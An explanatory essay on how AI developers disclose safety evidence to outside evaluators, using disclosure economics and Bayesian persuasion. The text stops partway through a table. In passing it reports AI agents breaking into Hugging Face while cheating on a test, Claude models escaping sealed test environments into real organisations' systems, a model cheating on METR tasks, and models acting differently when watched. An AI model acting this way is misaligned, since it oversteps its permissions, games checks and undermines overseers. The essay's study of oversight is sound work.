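# How AI developers disclose safety evidence to outside evaluators when neither side can fully commit

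## Developers, evaluators and the evidence that passes between them

The developers of advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about how safe those models are. They run most of the tests, keep the logs and know how training went. Outside evaluators judge a model, or a developer's safety practices, from the part of this evidence that the developer lets them see. An evaluator may be a nonprofit, such as METR or Apollo Research, or a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Safety evidence means anything that bears on how risky a model is, including test results, transcripts of the model at work, incident records, training details, what staff say, and access to the model itself.

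The exchange is largely voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluation. A developer can therefore withhold a result or end access, and an evaluator can withdraw, publish or ask for more. Economists have long studied similar exchanges between sellers and buyers and between firms and investors. The party acting strategically here is the developer, not the AI model. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, but that is a separate problem.

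Two sets of incidents made AI developers' disclosure to outside evaluators a public issue in autumn 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered the systems of real organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* traces that autumn's promises of outside scrutiny to these incidents. Both companies pledged to embed evaluators, whose staff would work within the developer's offices or systems, and by mid-November each had agreements to do so. Six large developers also signed a White House accord that mentions independent evaluation.

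### What each side wants

A developer wants a favourable judgement that other people will believe, and they are less likely to believe its own because it has a product to sell. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives trust as one reason for using outside testers and protection against "self-confirmation" as another, since a company's own testers may miss what they do not expect to find.

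A developer also wants to keep its methods secret. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A developer can instead show the material to an evaluator who reports only conclusions. But the information a developer most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

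The evaluator wants to get the answer right, keep its access and stay credible with the public. These aims can conflict, because a developer may not invite the evaluator back after a harsh report, while a soft report may damage the reputation that made the invitation worth having. METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses free model access from them, and NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this access, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also has to show that it can keep secrets. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model a codename, which staff use even among themselves, and making a restricted copy of its code for each evaluation.

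Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That is mostly right for unreleased models, because only the developer can grant access to them. Once a model is public, an evaluator can test it without the developer's permission. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models and had no company involvement. Testing after release comes too late to inform the release decision, and it doesn't cover training records or internal incidents.

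### Verifiable evidence and unverifiable claims

Some safety evidence is verifiable, meaning that the developer can withhold it but cannot fake it, because the evaluator can check it. The clearest case is a test that the evaluator runs on the model. A claim that the evaluator cannot check is unverifiable, and economists call it cheap talk. An example is a developer's statement that its internal results agree with the evaluator's, if the developer does not share those results.

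In practice, evaluators give such claims some weight. During its work on GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether METR's measurements might be misleading, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers raised its confidence in the results. This is reasonable if a false answer would have some consequences for the developer. A written statement is weaker evidence than a test, but it can embarrass a company after a leak or an incident, so it is rarely cheap talk in the game-theoretic sense.

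Many items mix the two. Anthropic's February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a staff survey in which none of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared this result with another Anthropic document and found that five of the 16 had first given more positive answers, then changed them when the company followed up. METR could check the count but not whether the follow-up had put pressure on the five.

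Whether an evaluator can check a developer's claim often depends on access. Evaluators need to be able to rerun a benchmark to check a reported score, and to search the training data to check a description of it. Staff testimony is harder to check. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators in OpenAI's November programme can ask the company for a formal statement about something they learned informally. Such a statement puts the claim on record as the company's but doesn't give evaluators a way to check it.

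Verifiable evidence can also mislead through selective disclosure, in which a developer shows the favourable part and withholds the rest without stating anything false. For example, a developer might accurately report how a model behaves with its safeguards on but leave out how it behaves once someone gets past them.

### What a developer can give or hold back

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the choices. It distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time, and divides the information into four kinds.

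| What the developer controls | Least | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Grey-box: also retrain on the evaluator's own data and see some internal signals, such as the probability of each word | White-box: full view of the model's internal states, and retraining towards any objective |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Share of the data with dangerous uses | Detailed composition, with controlled searches |
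| Deployment set-up | Standing instructions and tools | Non-public tool configurations and settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Yes-or-no assertions | Methods, sample sizes, error margins | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them, and of incident types | Design and performance figures | Direct access to filters and safety training data |
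| Time before release | Under a week | One to three weeks | 20 business days or more |

Each step to the right lets the evaluator rule out more. With black-box access, the evaluator can only sample the model's responses and can't try every prompt, so it may miss a dangerous ability. Word probabilities let it estimate how often a rare behaviour would occur without waiting for it to happen. Retraining can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training has hidden. Each step also has drawbacks for the developer. Outsiders can work out a model's size from its word probabilities, for instance, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Long evaluations tie up staff and can delay a launch.

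The rows do not substitute well for one another. A thousand pages of documents are little use to a team with four days to read them, and a full description of the training data will not reveal a hidden trigger that only inspecting the model's internals would find. Charnock and colleagues combine the rows into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Even AL1, the lowest, assumes at least 20 business days, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The survey reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator having white-box access to a closed model.

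METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that a developer can share a lot of evidence and still leave an evaluator's question unanswered. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. In the table's terms, this is black-box access with some extras. METR (2026) found OpenAI's frankness about internal incidents reassuring, but wanted to know whether further training would merely teach models to evade monitoring. It concluded that no evaluation of this type could answer this, because the answer lies in the developer's internal systems.

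### One engagement, from first contact to publication

METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report is unusually well documented and shows how many separate decisions an evaluation involves. The report argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging the work people gave it, and METR's task was to judge that argument.

1. Before 11 February 2026 the two sides settled terms, including a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could have picked another reviewer or none, and METR could have refused.
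2. On 11 February Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft, marking the passages it planned to cut from the public version. METR could still withdraw after this, but it could not publish what it had read. Anthropic could stop supplying material.
3. Over the next two weeks METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges. Anthropic could have declined any of them. METR could have stopped asking and reported the gap.
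4. On 25 February METR sent Anthropic its draft review. The developer now knew the likely verdict while the public did not, and could answer the criticism, revise its report or break off. METR could hold to its draft or withdraw it.
5. On 3 March Anthropic returned a revised report, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones in response. It could have kept them, or declined to review a second version.
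6. On 4 March METR submitted both versions of its review for Anthropic's approval. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It used the process only to have METR reword one minor point, and METR could have withdrawn the review instead of rewording it.
7. METR published on 12 March. It could still add to the record: METR (2026) undertook to issue an updated review if Anthropic's public version changed in ways that affected its opinions.

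A stage is a round of disclosure after which either side may continue or stop. Stopping at most of the points above required no justification to anyone. At step 6, Anthropic was probably restrained less by the contract than by having allowed METR to say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. After a veto, the public could have seen that something was missing. If the evaluator must keep even its involvement confidential, the developer has a silent exit, meaning it can leave without the public learning that it took part.

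The reworded point concerned how much Anthropic had changed the model's scale and training since its predecessor. That is a trade secret, but it also affects whether the predecessor's good behaviour is evidence of how the new model will behave. METR judged that the changes might be large enough to weaken that inference, though none of its main conclusions depended on the words it removed. Overall, it judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so part of its confidence came from evidence that Anthropic did not control.

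### Commitment and limited commitment

Commitment is the power to bind oneself in advance to a course of action, so that the promise holds even when breaking it would be to one's advantage. A developer commits itself when it signs away its veto over an evaluator's findings, as Anthropic did for METR in October 2026. An evaluator can commit itself by signing a non-disclosure agreement, because the developer can enforce the agreement in court.

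Limited commitment is more common. Promises about future disclosure, access or publication exist, but they can be broken or apply only in part. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November was narrower. According to an outside researcher quoted by Boise State Public Radio, only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work yet exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme but judged that it did not meet the pledge. No evaluator had a contract for the access Altman had promised, so none could insist on it.

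SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, reports its working conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to five days for OpenAI's Astra model and, NPR reports, got four. It reduced the scope of its work and went ahead. If an evaluator could commit to refusing anything under 20 days, developers might offer it more time. But it can't credibly threaten to refuse when the developer knows it will accept four days rather than nothing.

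### How a test result changes the evaluator's belief

The evaluator begins with an opinion of the model and revises it as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision by weighting each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model 50% likely to be safe. A safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. If the model passes:

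P(safe, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%

If it fails:

P(safe, given a failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 17%

The failure changes the evaluator's belief much more than the pass does, because half of all unsafe models pass while few safe ones fail. The evaluator expects a pass 70% of the time and a failure 30% of the time, and the average of the two later beliefs, weighted by those probabilities, is the original 50%. So although an honest test can raise or lower the evaluator's belief, nobody can expect it to do either on average.

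If better access allowed deeper testing that cut an unsafe model's chance of passing from 50% to 20%, a pass would raise the belief that the model is safe to about 82%, and a failure would lower it to about 11%. A developer can therefore benefit from a harder test if its model is safe, but does better with an easy one if the model is unsafe.

Real evaluators seldom know the two pass rates. METR tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in human working time, before GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at only half of them. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust and relied instead on the long-run trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

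A single disclosure can also shift more than one belief. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was notably good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

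The 64% and 17% figures rest on the assumption that the evaluator sees the result whether it is a pass or a failure. When the developer runs the test and can withhold a failure, the evaluator has to consider how likely a developer with a bad result would have been to disclose it.

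## What a developer reveals in a single disclosure

Suppose a developer has run one safety test, and the evaluator knows this. The score is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, where higher means safer, and the evaluator initially thinks all five are equally likely. The developer can show the score or stay silent, and it wants the evaluator's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

If developers always stayed silent, the evaluator would estimate 0.5, the average. A developer that scored 0.75 or 1 would do better by disclosing its result. Once developers with those scores disclose, silence can only mean 0, 0.25 or 0.5, so the evaluator's estimate after silence drops to 0.25. A developer with 0.5 then gains by disclosing. After that, silence can only mean 0 or 0.25, which average 0.125, so a developer with 0.25 discloses too. Only a developer that scored 0 has no reason to disclose, and the evaluator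 can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this chain of inference unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The same reasoning should apply to vague statements about safety, so an evaluator who hears "our model scored at least 0.5" should assume that it scored 0.5.

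Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the result without following the chain. Any developer can show its exact score, so none will accept an estimate below it. If the evaluator reasons correctly, its estimates are right on average. Since none are too low, none can be too high either, so the evaluator estimates every developer's score correctly.

The argument needs no repeated dealings and no law that compels disclosure, only a bar on lying. But it does need all of the following:

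- The evaluator knows that the developer has the result. In Milgrom's version the buyer can even check the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- The result is verifiable, and checking it costs nothing.
- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- The developer always wants a higher estimate, and both sides agree on which results are better.
- The evaluator can absorb everything the developer shows.
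- The evaluator thinks through the developer's motives and treats silence with full suspicion. Whether people do this is a question for experiments.

### When disclosure is costly

Disclosing a test result can expose trade secrets. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and Verrecchia's 1983 paper on company managers examine what happens when disclosure has a cost.

Let the score be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and let disclosure cost the developer an amount c, measured in the same units. Developers with scores above some threshold t disclose and the rest stay silent. The silent scores run from 0 to t, so the evaluator estimates t/2 when it hears nothing. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two choices:

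t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

At a disclosure cost of 0.1, developers withhold scores below 0.2, and the evaluator estimates a withheld score at 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no developer discloses.

Some hidden results are better than the evaluator assumes. A developer with a score of 0.15 accepts an estimate of 0.1, because disclosing the score would raise the estimate by only 0.05 and give away secrets worth 0.1. So an evaluator that always takes silence to mean the worst possible result will underrate developers whose secrets are valuable and whose results are poor but not the worst.

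The threshold also depends on how much the developer cares about the evaluator's opinion. If a point on the evaluator's scale is worth only half a point to the developer, the threshold doubles to 4c. This matters for AI because a developer can usually release a model whatever the evaluator thinks of it.

*Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides by Xu Jiang (2025), solves Verrecchia's model for scores that follow a bell curve. There is again a threshold, which rises with the cost of disclosure. Researchers have used this result to predict that companies facing more competition disclose less, because rivals can do more with what they learn. If the same holds for AI, developers will share less as competition between them increases.

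Hiding results does not always harm society. Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is socially optimal, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. A good seller's gain from proving its quality comes partly at the expense of sellers that do not disclose, while the cost of the proof is a loss to society. Jovanovic warned that this conclusion seems to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality. The conclusion also applies poorly to AI safety, where a bad result may lead a developer to delay a release or add safeguards, and so protect people outside the exchange.

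### When the evaluator doesn't know whether a result exists

Companies also withhold information that would cost them nothing to release. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain this with a model in which a manager may have no information and cannot prove it. A manager who withholds bad news can then look like one who has no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model further.

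For a developer, let q be the probability that a test result exists. If it does, the score is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and disclosure is free. An evaluator that hears nothing has two explanations to weigh:

- The developer has no result. This has probability 1 − q, and the evaluator's best estimate of the score is then the plain average, 1/2.
- The developer has a result below the threshold t and is withholding it. This has probability q × t, and the average score is then t/2.

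Weighting the two estimates by their probabilities gives:

estimate after silence = [(1 − q)/2 + q t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q t]

Because disclosure is free, a developer at the threshold is indifferent when this estimate equals its own score, t. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

q t² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

The table gives the threshold for several values of q, along with two other quantities that follow from it.

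| Chance that a result exists (q) | Developers withhold scores below | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 1/6 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 1/11 | 10% | 90% |

The more certain the evaluator is that a result exists, the lower a score must be for the developer to benefit from hiding it. A developer with a score of 0.25 stays silent when q is 75% but discloses when q is 96%, because the evaluator would then estimate a silent developer's score at only 1/6. An evaluator can therefore get a developer to disclose worse results just by learning which tests the developer has run.

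However, even a little doubt about whether a result exists lets developers hide many bad scores. When the evaluator is 99% sure that a result exists, developers can still safely hide the worst 9% of scores. Halving the threshold from 1/3 to 1/6 requires cutting the doubt from 25% to 4%. Other developers' silence also hurts those that really have no result. At q = 75%, the evaluator estimates their score at 1/3, although their expected score is 1/2.

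Monitoring which tests a developer runs can also backfire. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that when evidence is costly to gather, a sender can commit to gathering less of it if the receiver watches the process. The paper argues that this carries over to Dye's setting, but acknowledges that open evidence-gathering may do better in some cases where the sender can hide what it finds. An AI developer might likewise skip a test if it would have to admit running it.

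Outside news also changes the threshold. Suppose an independent researcher shows that the score cannot be above 0.5, and the evaluator still thinks it 75% likely that the developer has its own result. The range of possible scores has halved, so the threshold also halves, from 1/3 to 1/6. A developer with a score of 0.25 would have kept quiet before the news but now discloses to show that its result is less bad than the evaluator fears. Jung and Kwon describe the same pattern among company managers and point out that such a disclosure suggests the managers had been withholding the information.

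Trust, by contrast, reduces disclosure. Xu Jiang explains that a company the market expects to be good discloses less because it gets more benefit of the doubt when it says nothing. If an evaluator is sure that a developer's score lies between 0.5 and 1, and q is 75%, the developer will withhold any score below about 0.67. A less trusted developer, whose score could be anywhere from 0 to 1, would disclose a 0.6.

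### Both explanations as cases of one model

Economists long treated disclosure costs and doubt about whether evidence exists as rival explanations for silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, October 2026) combines them by letting the cost of disclosure vary at random. Only the sender knows its cost, and a sender with no evidence has an infinite cost.

In this model, a developer discloses when its score minus its cost is at least the estimate it would get by staying silent. That estimate is the average score of the developers that stay silent. If the cost is always zero, the result is unravelling. A fixed positive cost gives Verrecchia's model, and a cost that is either zero or infinite gives Dye's.

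When both frictions are present, with a 75% chance that a result exists and a disclosure cost of 0.1, the developer withholds scores below about 0.44, according to an equation that the paper adapts from Jung and Kwon. It would withhold scores below 0.2 if there were only the cost, and below 0.33 if there were only doubt about whether a result exists.

Bertomeu and colleagues also prove that, with the lowest possible score set to zero, full disclosure is a possible outcome if and only if the cost of disclosing never exceeds the score. Every developer is then at least as well off disclosing as it would be if the evaluator assumed the worst. This corrects the common belief that any disclosure cost is enough to prevent unravelling. A cost that shrinks with the score can meet the condition, but a fixed cost can't, because some scores are always lower than the cost.

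Suppose a developer loses a quarter of its score by disclosing, perhaps because safer models use more valuable methods. Then the only stable outcome is that everyone discloses. If the loss is three quarters of the score, full disclosure is still possible, provided the evaluator treats silence as a score of zero, but complete silence is possible too. When every developer is silent, the evaluator estimates each score at 0.5, and even a developer with a perfect score of 1 would keep only 0.25 if it disclosed.

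When both outcomes are possible, Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the one with less disclosure. A silent developer could tell the evaluator, "Everyone in my position would stay silent, so treat me as average." In the example, every developer gains if the evaluator accepts this, so they would all say it. Average is then the correct estimate, and the evaluator has no good reason to reject the argument. Unravelling that depends only on the evaluator's suspicion is therefore fragile when disclosure is burdensome.

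Extreme risks can strengthen unravelling. The paper gives an example in which scores have no lower limit and very bad ones are fairly common. Whatever a developer's score, those with worse scores are on average at least one unit below it. A developer that stays silent is grouped with them, so any developer whose disclosure cost is less than one unit discloses. Safety evidence might behave like this if a hidden result could point to a catastrophe. But the developer's losses would have to grow in proportion to the evaluator's fears, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth, while the harm to other people has no such limit.

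Varying disclosure costs also help explain why companies volunteer bad news, which a single threshold would rule out. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that did or did not forecast their earnings. They estimated an average disclosure cost of 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of 4.0. By that estimate, about a third of companies would benefit from making a forecast whether the news was good or bad. Earnings forecasts are very different from safety tests, but the finding is a reason not to read too much into candour, since a developer that reports one bad result may just have had little to lose by disclosing it.

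### Which assumptions fit AI safety evidence

The assumption that the evaluator knows what evidence exists fits AI developers worst. Developers run many internal tests, and outsiders rarely see a complete list. Shaofei Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) studies a similar problem with hedge funds, whose managers trade with their own money before they approach investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so even a long record may leave out earlier losses. A developer could likewise begin its reported results at the point in training where they start to look good, and it could also hide repeat tests.

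Jiang's hedge fund managers sometimes pass over their most flattering record. When two starting dates make the fund look equally good, the manager never chooses the later one, because newer funds could not match the longer record. This suggests an evaluator should give some credit to a long, continuous series of results, even if it includes early failures.

An evaluator knows which results exist from tests it ran itself. For the developer's tests, it needs a list it can check, for example against the logs of the computers that ran them. Without that check, the evaluator cannot verify a developer's statement that it ran no other tests.

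Limited time is a problem even when the evaluator knows about every test. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer has five independent scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the evaluator has time for two. The developer shows 0.9 and 0.7. The evaluator should assume that the other three lie between 0 and 0.7, so its best estimate of the average of all five is 0.53, well below the 0.8 average of the two it saw. An evaluator with four days to test a model is in much the same position. It can lower its estimate to allow for the results it hasn't seen, but it still doesn't know what they are.

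Developers also have more than one audience. In *Private disclosure*, de Meza (1984) shows that a truthful monopolist may reveal too little when customers rank the same facts differently. Evidence that a model can do the work of an AI researcher may excite investors but alarm safety evaluators. A developer that says nothing about this ability could be hiding a strong result from evaluators or a weak one from investors, so neither group can be sure that the silence hides news it would consider bad.

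### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Some safety evidence would harm the public if it were published. For example, the record of a test in which a model gave workable advice on making a pathogen could help someone make one. Publishing such evidence usually does the most harm when the result is worst, which is the opposite of what unravelling requires. An evaluator therefore can't tell from silence alone whether a developer is protecting the public or its launch date.

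A developer can publish the score and keep the transcripts private, but the evidence then loses much of its value because outsiders can barely verify the score. To check it, they need the questions, the answers and the grading, which are the parts that are dangerous to release.

A developer can avoid most of the danger of publication by showing the full record privately to an evaluator, who publishes only a conclusion. If the developer refuses even this, it can't use that danger to justify its refusal, so the evaluator has more reason to be suspicious. Private disclosure still takes staff time and carries some risk of a leak.

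Private disclosure does not reduce an evaluator's doubt about which results exist. In the earlier example with both frictions, removing the cost entirely would lower the threshold from 0.44 to 0.33, while a verified list of tests that removed only the doubt would lower it to 0.2. If the evaluator is already 96% sure that a result exists, the threshold starts at 0.29, and removing the cost lowers it slightly more (to 0.17) than removing the doubt (to 0.2). Evaluators that know little about a developer's internal testing should probably ask for the list first.

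Private disclosure benefits the public only if the evaluator is free to report its conclusions, or the developer's refusal to show the evidence. Even then, the public has to trust the evaluator, as readers of METR's reworded review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report had to.

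## Choosing which tests to run and promising to report them

A developer often chooses which safety tests to run as well as which results to withhold. It decides which questions to ask, how hard the testers try to bring out a dangerous ability, and what score counts as a pass. Each choice affects how likely an unsafe model is to pass.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much someone can gain from choosing the test, even when the audience knows exactly what they are doing. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses the forensic tests and witnesses for a case and must by law report whatever they show. To apply their numbers to a developer, suppose both sides think a model is 30% likely to be safe, and the evaluator approves any model it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. The evaluator refuses if there is no test, and approves 30% of the time if the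 test is perfect.

The developer does better with a test that every safe model passes, along with 3/7 (about 43%) of unsafe ones:

P(pass) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%

P(safe, given a pass) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

The evaluator therefore approves 60% of the time, even though it knows that only 30% of such models are safe and that the developer designed the test to win approval. Bayes' rule requires only that the evaluator's beliefs after the test average 30%. A failure lowers the belief that the model is safe to zero, which doesn't hurt the developer because the evaluator would have refused at 30% anyway. The drop to zero allows a pass to raise the belief to 50%. If a pass raised it any higher, the developer could let more unsafe models pass and still win approval.

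The evaluator gains nothing from this test. If the evaluator refused every model, it would be right 70% of the time. With the test, it is right about all of the 40% of models it refuses and half of the 60% it approves, which is also 70%.

The developer chooses a more informative test when the evaluator is stricter. If the evaluator approves only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the developer's best test passes about 5% of unsafe models, and the approval rate drops to 33%. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* about sellers who pay for tests and decide whether to disclose the results. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a higher certification standard could make them more informative.

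### When the promise may not hold

The 60% approval rate depends on the evaluator trusting the developer to report a failure. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) weakens that assumption. The developer announces a test and a reporting rule. With probability χ, the report follows the rule. Otherwise, the developer learns whether the model is safe and reports whatever it likes. The evaluator sees the report but not whether the rule produced it. χ could represent the chance that the testing team resists pressure from management.

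A developer that is free to choose always reports a pass. A reported pass is still worth 50% only if no more than 3/7 of unsafe models receive one, whether from the test or from interference. The developer therefore has to announce a harder test. If x is the share of unsafe models that pass the announced test, then:

χx + (1 − χ) = 3/7, so x = (χ − 4/7) / χ

| Chance that the report follows the rule (χ) | Unsafe models that pass the announced test | Chance that a model with a reported pass is safe | Approval rate |
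|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| 57% (4/7) | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

At χ = 4/7, the announced test is perfect, so the developer cannot make it harder. Below that point, even a perfect test cannot make a reported pass convincing, so the evaluator rejects every model, including the safe ones. A tiny loss of trust can therefore cut the approval rate from 60% to zero.

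Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust. They prove that one occurs, for some starting belief and some level of credibility, whenever the sender could benefit from persuasion at all. They also show that it rarely happens just below full credibility, so a promise that will almost certainly hold is usually almost as good as a binding one. The credibility needed depends on the evaluator's standard. If the evaluator demands 90% confidence instead of 50%, the collapse comes at a χ of about 95%. Evaluators who judge catastrophic risks presumably want high confidence, so even slight doubts about a developer's reporting could make its tests useless to them.

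Distrust can also help the audience. In the paper's main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The firm can invest heavily, a little or not at all. If the bank is fully credible, the leader orders a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is credible only two thirds of the time, the vague report would no longer persuade the firm to invest heavily, so the leader does best by ordering a report that fully reveals the state of the economy. The firm's expected profit then rises to 1/3.

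An evaluator that can only approve or refuse doesn't get this benefit. In the developer's example, a failure already proves that the model is unsafe, so the developer has no further bad news to disclose. The evaluator decides correctly 70% of the time at every value of χ. An evaluator that could also recommend a limited release might gain from being harder to convince.

Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, cite earlier work on three sources of commitment: the wish to keep one's influence in future dealings, formal contracts, and the choice of who staffs an institution. A developer could use the third by putting people known for their independence in charge of testing.

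### Commitment when evidence cannot be faked

Commitment has the opposite effect when the developer can withhold evidence but not lie about it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) shows this with a model that covers both cases.

Suppose the developer in the running example has proof of whether its model is safe. If it can't commit to a disclosure policy, it publishes the proof whenever the model is safe. The evaluator therefore infers from silence that the model is unsafe, and approves only the safe models, which is 30% of the time. A developer that could commit would do better by promising never to publish proof of safety, and to publish proof of danger for only 4/7 of unsafe models. It would then stay silent about all the safe models and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. The evaluator would think a silent developer's model 50% likely to be safe, and would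 approve it. The approval rate would again be 60%.

So an evaluator should welcome a promise to report everything, but be wary of a disclosure rule that the developer designed. A blanket policy of not publishing certain kinds of results could work like the promise in the example, because it gives the developer an innocent explanation for staying silent.

Fréchette and colleagues tested the theory on 384 New York University students in 24 laboratory sessions. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red and two blue balls. A receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and a sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first published a plan for what to say about each colour. In sessions with partial commitment, the sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. The chance that the published plan determined the message was 20%, 80% or 100%,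 depending on the session. Senders could lie in half the sessions, and in the rest they could only tell the truth or withhold the colour. The students played 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and the researchers analysed the last ten.

The table shows how much the senders' messages revealed, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they revealed everything.

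| Chance that the published plan applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Senders can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment made the messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could not, as the theory predicts. Receivers also gave much more weight to the published plan when it was sure to apply than when it had only a 20% chance of applying. But the changes were smaller than predicted, especially among senders who couldn't lie. With full commitment, the theory predicts that senders will reveal the same amount of information whether or not they can lie, but the students revealed more than twice as much when they could not.

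Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". In the sessions with 80% commitment, about a third of the published plans looked as if the sender had no power to commit. Senders who could lie planned to say "red" whatever the colour, so the receiver learned nothing from the message. Those who couldn't lie planned to reveal a red ball and stay silent about a blue one, so the receiver could work out the colour either way.

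These results suggest that verifiable evidence is more useful in practice than the theory implies, because many senders don't exploit the chance to commit to staying silent. Companies with lawyers and months to plan may be better at exploiting that chance than students playing for $2.

Receivers in the experiment did not switch neatly from blue to red at 50%, and the most profitable plan for a sender was more informative than the theoretical one. A developer that designed its test to leave the evaluator exactly at a 50% threshold would probably win approval less often than the theory predicts.

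### Repeating a test in secret

Without telling a lie, a developer can also run a test until its model passes and report only the pass. Suppose that an unsafe model passes a test 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that an unsafe model passes at least once in five tries is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. If the evaluator initially thinks the model 30% likely to be safe, a pass on the only run raises that to 66%. A pass selected from up to five runs raises it to just 39%:

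P(safe, given at least one pass in five) ≈ 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.67) ≈ 39%

| Runs the developer can make | Unsafe models that pass at least once | Chance that a model with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 66% |
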